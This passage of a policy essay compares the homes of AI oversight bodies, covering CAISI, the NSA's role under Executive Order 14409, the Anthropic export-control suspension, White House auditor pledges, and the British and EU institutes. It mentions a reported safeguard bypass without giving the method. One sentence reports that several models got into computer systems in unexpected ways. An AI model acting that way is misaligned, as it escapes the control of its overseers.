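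CAISI's budget is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026, because the center also got a $10 million loan spread over two years.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Its first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. When a Commerce Secretary forced out the head of NIST's predecessor in 1953, scientists protested until he got his job back. Burns did not get his job back. He had barely started, and the center was too young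 to have many defenders outside the field.

None of this looks much like capture. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, perhaps because it prefers an overseer that can't punish it, or because it finds the tests useful. Nobody has shown that AI companies wanted Burns gone. The pressure on the center has come mostly from politicians.

The evidence on rigor is mixed. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, including Christiano. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI institute and none found by CAISI. This is an imperfect measure, because the companies decide what to list and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Still, the result is disappointing for an office whose main job is finding such weaknesses.

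### What Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the NSA, the Treasury and CISA 60 days to set up a new system for examining models.

The system starts with classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The agencies use the tests to set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.

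If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps the developer choose these partners, who may get the model well before the public does. An earlier draft would have asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

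All of this is voluntary. The order explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release, so the NSA's director can label a model but can't block its release. The label also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous virus would not qualify.

Much of the system is secret. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for making them public. The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but chose not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and that companies may decline to take part. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems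 could attract attackers, a plausible risk given the Snowden leaks.

The order also reversed the relationship between NIST and the NSA. NIST's institute chaired the 2024 task force, and the NSA was a member. Under the order, the NSA's director makes the decision, and NIST is one of several bodies that the agencies consult on setting up the system. CISA, a formal partner, is poorly equipped to balance the NSA. It has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

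The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centers don't take money from AI developers, which would protect them from capture. But they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of industry. Because the NSA is suspected of planting a back door in the Dual EC encryption standard, some cryptographers would probably want a checker with no ties to the department.

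The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, but also a reason to examine the model carefully, so its reviews could become more lenient or more rigorous.

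There is no public evidence yet of how rigorous the NSA's tests are. The secrecy fits what reputation theory predicts for an intelligence agency, but the president ordered it, so it doesn't confirm the prediction.

The Department of Energy also has secret expertise, and so far it has offered advice and left decisions about release to others. Its nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, but the department's record offers little evidence of how it would use a veto.

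### What the center stopped publishing

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the testing center to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The center could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work the center was already doing.

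It is hard to say what CAISI stopped publishing. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes a public record of more than forty evaluations, but NIST lists only a handful of reports on particular models, so CAISI probably shared most of its evaluations only with developers and other agencies.

Some public reports also continued. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published a summary of its tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and six days later the center and its British counterpart published tests of Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, along with new guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027. The Associated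 Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

NIST's list has no report on an American model since the halt, but it had few before. The model evaluations it lists from June 2025 to May 2026 also concern Chinese models, mainly from DeepSeek. The last reports on American models tested before release are from late 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute and did the testing jointly with Britain. The halt therefore seems to have prevented new public reports on American models more than it ended an existing practice. Nobody has published the directive, so its exact scope is uncertain.

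The reports on Chinese models are careful work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers warn that the simulated network, unlike real ones, had no defenders. They also ran the American models with their safeguards off, to measure how dangerous the models could be.

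The report doesn't name the American models in these comparisons. The GLM-5.2 summary names two, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but both were months old. Readers can learn roughly how far Chinese models trail American ones, but not which American model is the most dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

The best defense of the halt is that a report showing how to get around a model's safeguards can help criminals until the developer fixes the problem. The Journal reported that officials were worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The argument is much weaker for a report that gives only scores or comes out after a fix. It is also hard to reconcile with what the center kept publishing. Shortly before Kimi K3 became available to download, the center reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. That report is defensible too, since users needed the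 warning and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. But officials haven't publicly explained how they decide which findings to publish.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the center publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned American businesses about flaws in Chinese models. His objection suggests that the center had won some support beyond AI safety advocates, but it didn't visibly bring back reports on American models.

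The halt probably hurts the center's moral reputation most. If an agency publishes the weaknesses of foreign products but not domestic ones, people may reasonably conclude that it is promoting domestic industry, even if every report is accurate. Openness helped NIST recover from Dual EC, but NIST can no longer be open in that way about its work on American models.

### The eighteen-day suspension

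On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying that it could no longer provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person without a license. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't separate them from its other users, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

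*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the decision to a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and the letter followed.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It added that the US government, Britain's institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, which is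 reason for some caution about its account, but the government has not published a competing one.

The controls ended on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

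The shutdown decision showed little rigor. The government's own testing center, in the same department, seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but according to Transformer, those tests had little influence. The decision came from a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to reopen access. The government may still have been right about the danger, but outsiders can't tell because it published neither the evidence nor a standard.

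Rasser calls a system in which private, unchecked corporate claims decide public outcomes "the very definition of capture". Capture in the strict sense is hard to show here. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI but is also one of its largest investors, so it isn't clear that Amazon gained from the shutdown. A company that reports a dangerous flaw in another company's product may also be helping the public. The failure was that no expert body had to confirm the report before the government acted.

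Retaliation is another possible explanation. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, publicly called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser mentions the theory but doesn't rely on it. The quick reversal is slight evidence against it, since officials who wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the controls much longer.

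The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law clearly covers sending software abroad, but a foreign user who types a question into a model on an American server never receives the model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Two think tanks with very different politics both described the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Cato Institute, which is libertarian and dislikes approval regulation, called it "a licensing system in disguise". It considers the FDA's process deeply flawed, but thinks the FDA at least has to give technical reasons and follow known steps. The Center for American Progress, which leans Democratic, worried that a president could secretly favor companies he liked, or give one political party's organization early access to a model before an election.

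The Center for American Progress and Cato agree on procedure more than on substance. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the government restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Cato wants a narrower law limited to significant risks. It also warns that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Mythos case is more troubling for developers because Anthropic, by its own account, had cooperated with government testers and still faced action.

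The Commerce Department acted quickly against a rich American company, which counts against the expectation that a trade department would be soft on industry. But it hasn't shown that it would block a model on the advice of its own scientists.

### The White House and the companies' auditors

By autumn the White House was supervising AI companies more directly. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord that included board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

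Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its vice chairs are Michael, the Pentagon official who had insulted Anthropic's chief executive; Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. These leaders give the Force plenty of political authority, but its expertise in testing models is less obvious, and its stated purpose is closer to promoting AI than to policing it.

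On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as several had done that year.

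The pledges set a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit. They remain voluntary, and the companies choose and pay their auditors. Unlike Boeing's safety checkers, these auditors will have no federal rules to apply, only standards the companies write themselves. The audits could still produce useful information if the auditors publish what they find, and it is easier to hold a company to a signed pledge with a date than to a vague promise.

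The White House has also drawn the testing center closer. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. That hope is understandable, since the center's tests of Fable had little influence in June.

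The center might also gain influence over decisions while losing the distance that makes its findings believable. Carpenter's theory implies this would be a poor trade in the long run, because an agency becomes hard to overrule by winning supporters the president doesn't control.

### Britain's institute and Europe's office

Britain also houses its AI testers in a department that wants AI companies to invest and succeed, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They began in 2023 as a government task force, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. On the same day the department signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

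The British institute's budget is about eight times the American center's according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The ratios differ mostly because the two outlets count the American money differently, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

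The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release. Companies give it access because they value its tests and perhaps because they want to avoid legislation. Its influence also comes partly from its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, so the institute can draw on an intelligence agency's skills without being part of one.

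It has also kept publishing, including about American models. In April 2026 it released its tests of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, less than two months before American officials told their center to pause. The British body reported what the model achieved without giving instructions that an attacker could follow, which weakens the claim that any public result about such a model is too dangerous.

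A body that depends on voluntary access risks losing it if it offends companies too badly. Britain's institute has never publicly had to choose between publishing an unwelcome result and keeping its access, so its good reputation among developers is weak evidence that it would stand up to them.

The EU went further and passed a law, the AI Act. The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 within the Commission's department for digital policy. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in most of the American bills. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

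These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

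| Body in December 2026 | Home | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | NIST, with reported informal ties to the White House | No | No |
| NSA, under the June order | Department of Defense | No | No |
| Commerce Department leadership | Department of Commerce | Not under any settled authority | Yes, through export licenses, on disputed legal grounds |
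| AI Security Institute | Britain's science ministry | No | No |
| AI Office | European Commission | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |

The AI Office also has competing mandates, because some of its staff help European companies develop and adopt AI. It isn't independent either, since the commissioners it answers to are politicians who also negotiate trade with the United States. But the companies that dominate the frontier are mostly American, so the office mostly polices different firms from the ones it promotes. That makes the conflict milder than in Washington, though it could produce the opposite bias, toward being strict with foreign firms.

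The law gave the office some leverage before it could fine anyone. In 2025 the office published a code of practice that companies could follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Campaign groups complained that the large developers had too much influence over the drafting. That may be a sign of capture, but it is also hard to write workable rules without consulting the only people who have built the product. In December 2026 the office had held its enforcement powers for four months, and it was too early to judge how it would use them.

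### Whether the home explains the difference

The American record doesn't support the conclusion that a science ministry is a better home than a standards institute. CAISI stayed in NIST from 2023 to 2026, while its duties, leaders and freedom to publish all changed. Its home can't by itself explain those changes, and the change of president in January 2025 explains them better.

Britain also changed its government, in July 2024, and the new one kept the institute and its funding. That suggests agreement between the main parties may protect a testing body more than its place in government does. Money is another plausible explanation, because a body with three times the staff will find more weaknesses, and companies will find its tests more useful, whichever agency houses it. Nobody can separate these effects by comparing two countries.

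The models also got better at hacking. In 2024 they weren't very good at it, so a public report on a model's hacking ability carried little risk. By April 2026 one model, Mythos, was good enough at it that its maker held it back. Even the officials of 2024 might have kept more secret if they had faced Mythos, though Britain's continued publishing suggests that they wouldn't have needed to withhold everything.

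Politicians also choose an oversight body's home to get the results they want. The administration gave the NSA the decisive role in judging models after removing the testing center's director. If the NSA's system turns out to be secretive and hard to challenge, officials may have chosen the agency for that reason, and they might have made another agency behave the same way.

The home did affect which tools officials had. When American officials wanted to stop Fable quickly in June 2026, they used the Commerce Department because it had an export law that they could stretch to cover the model. Congress had designed that law for something else, and argument over whether it applied took up most of the next 18 days. Europe's office, by contrast, had powers that legislators wrote for AI before the emergency. NIST had no power similar to the export law, so anyone could ignore its testers without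 breaking a rule. The NSA could run tests in secret because secrecy is part of its ordinary work.
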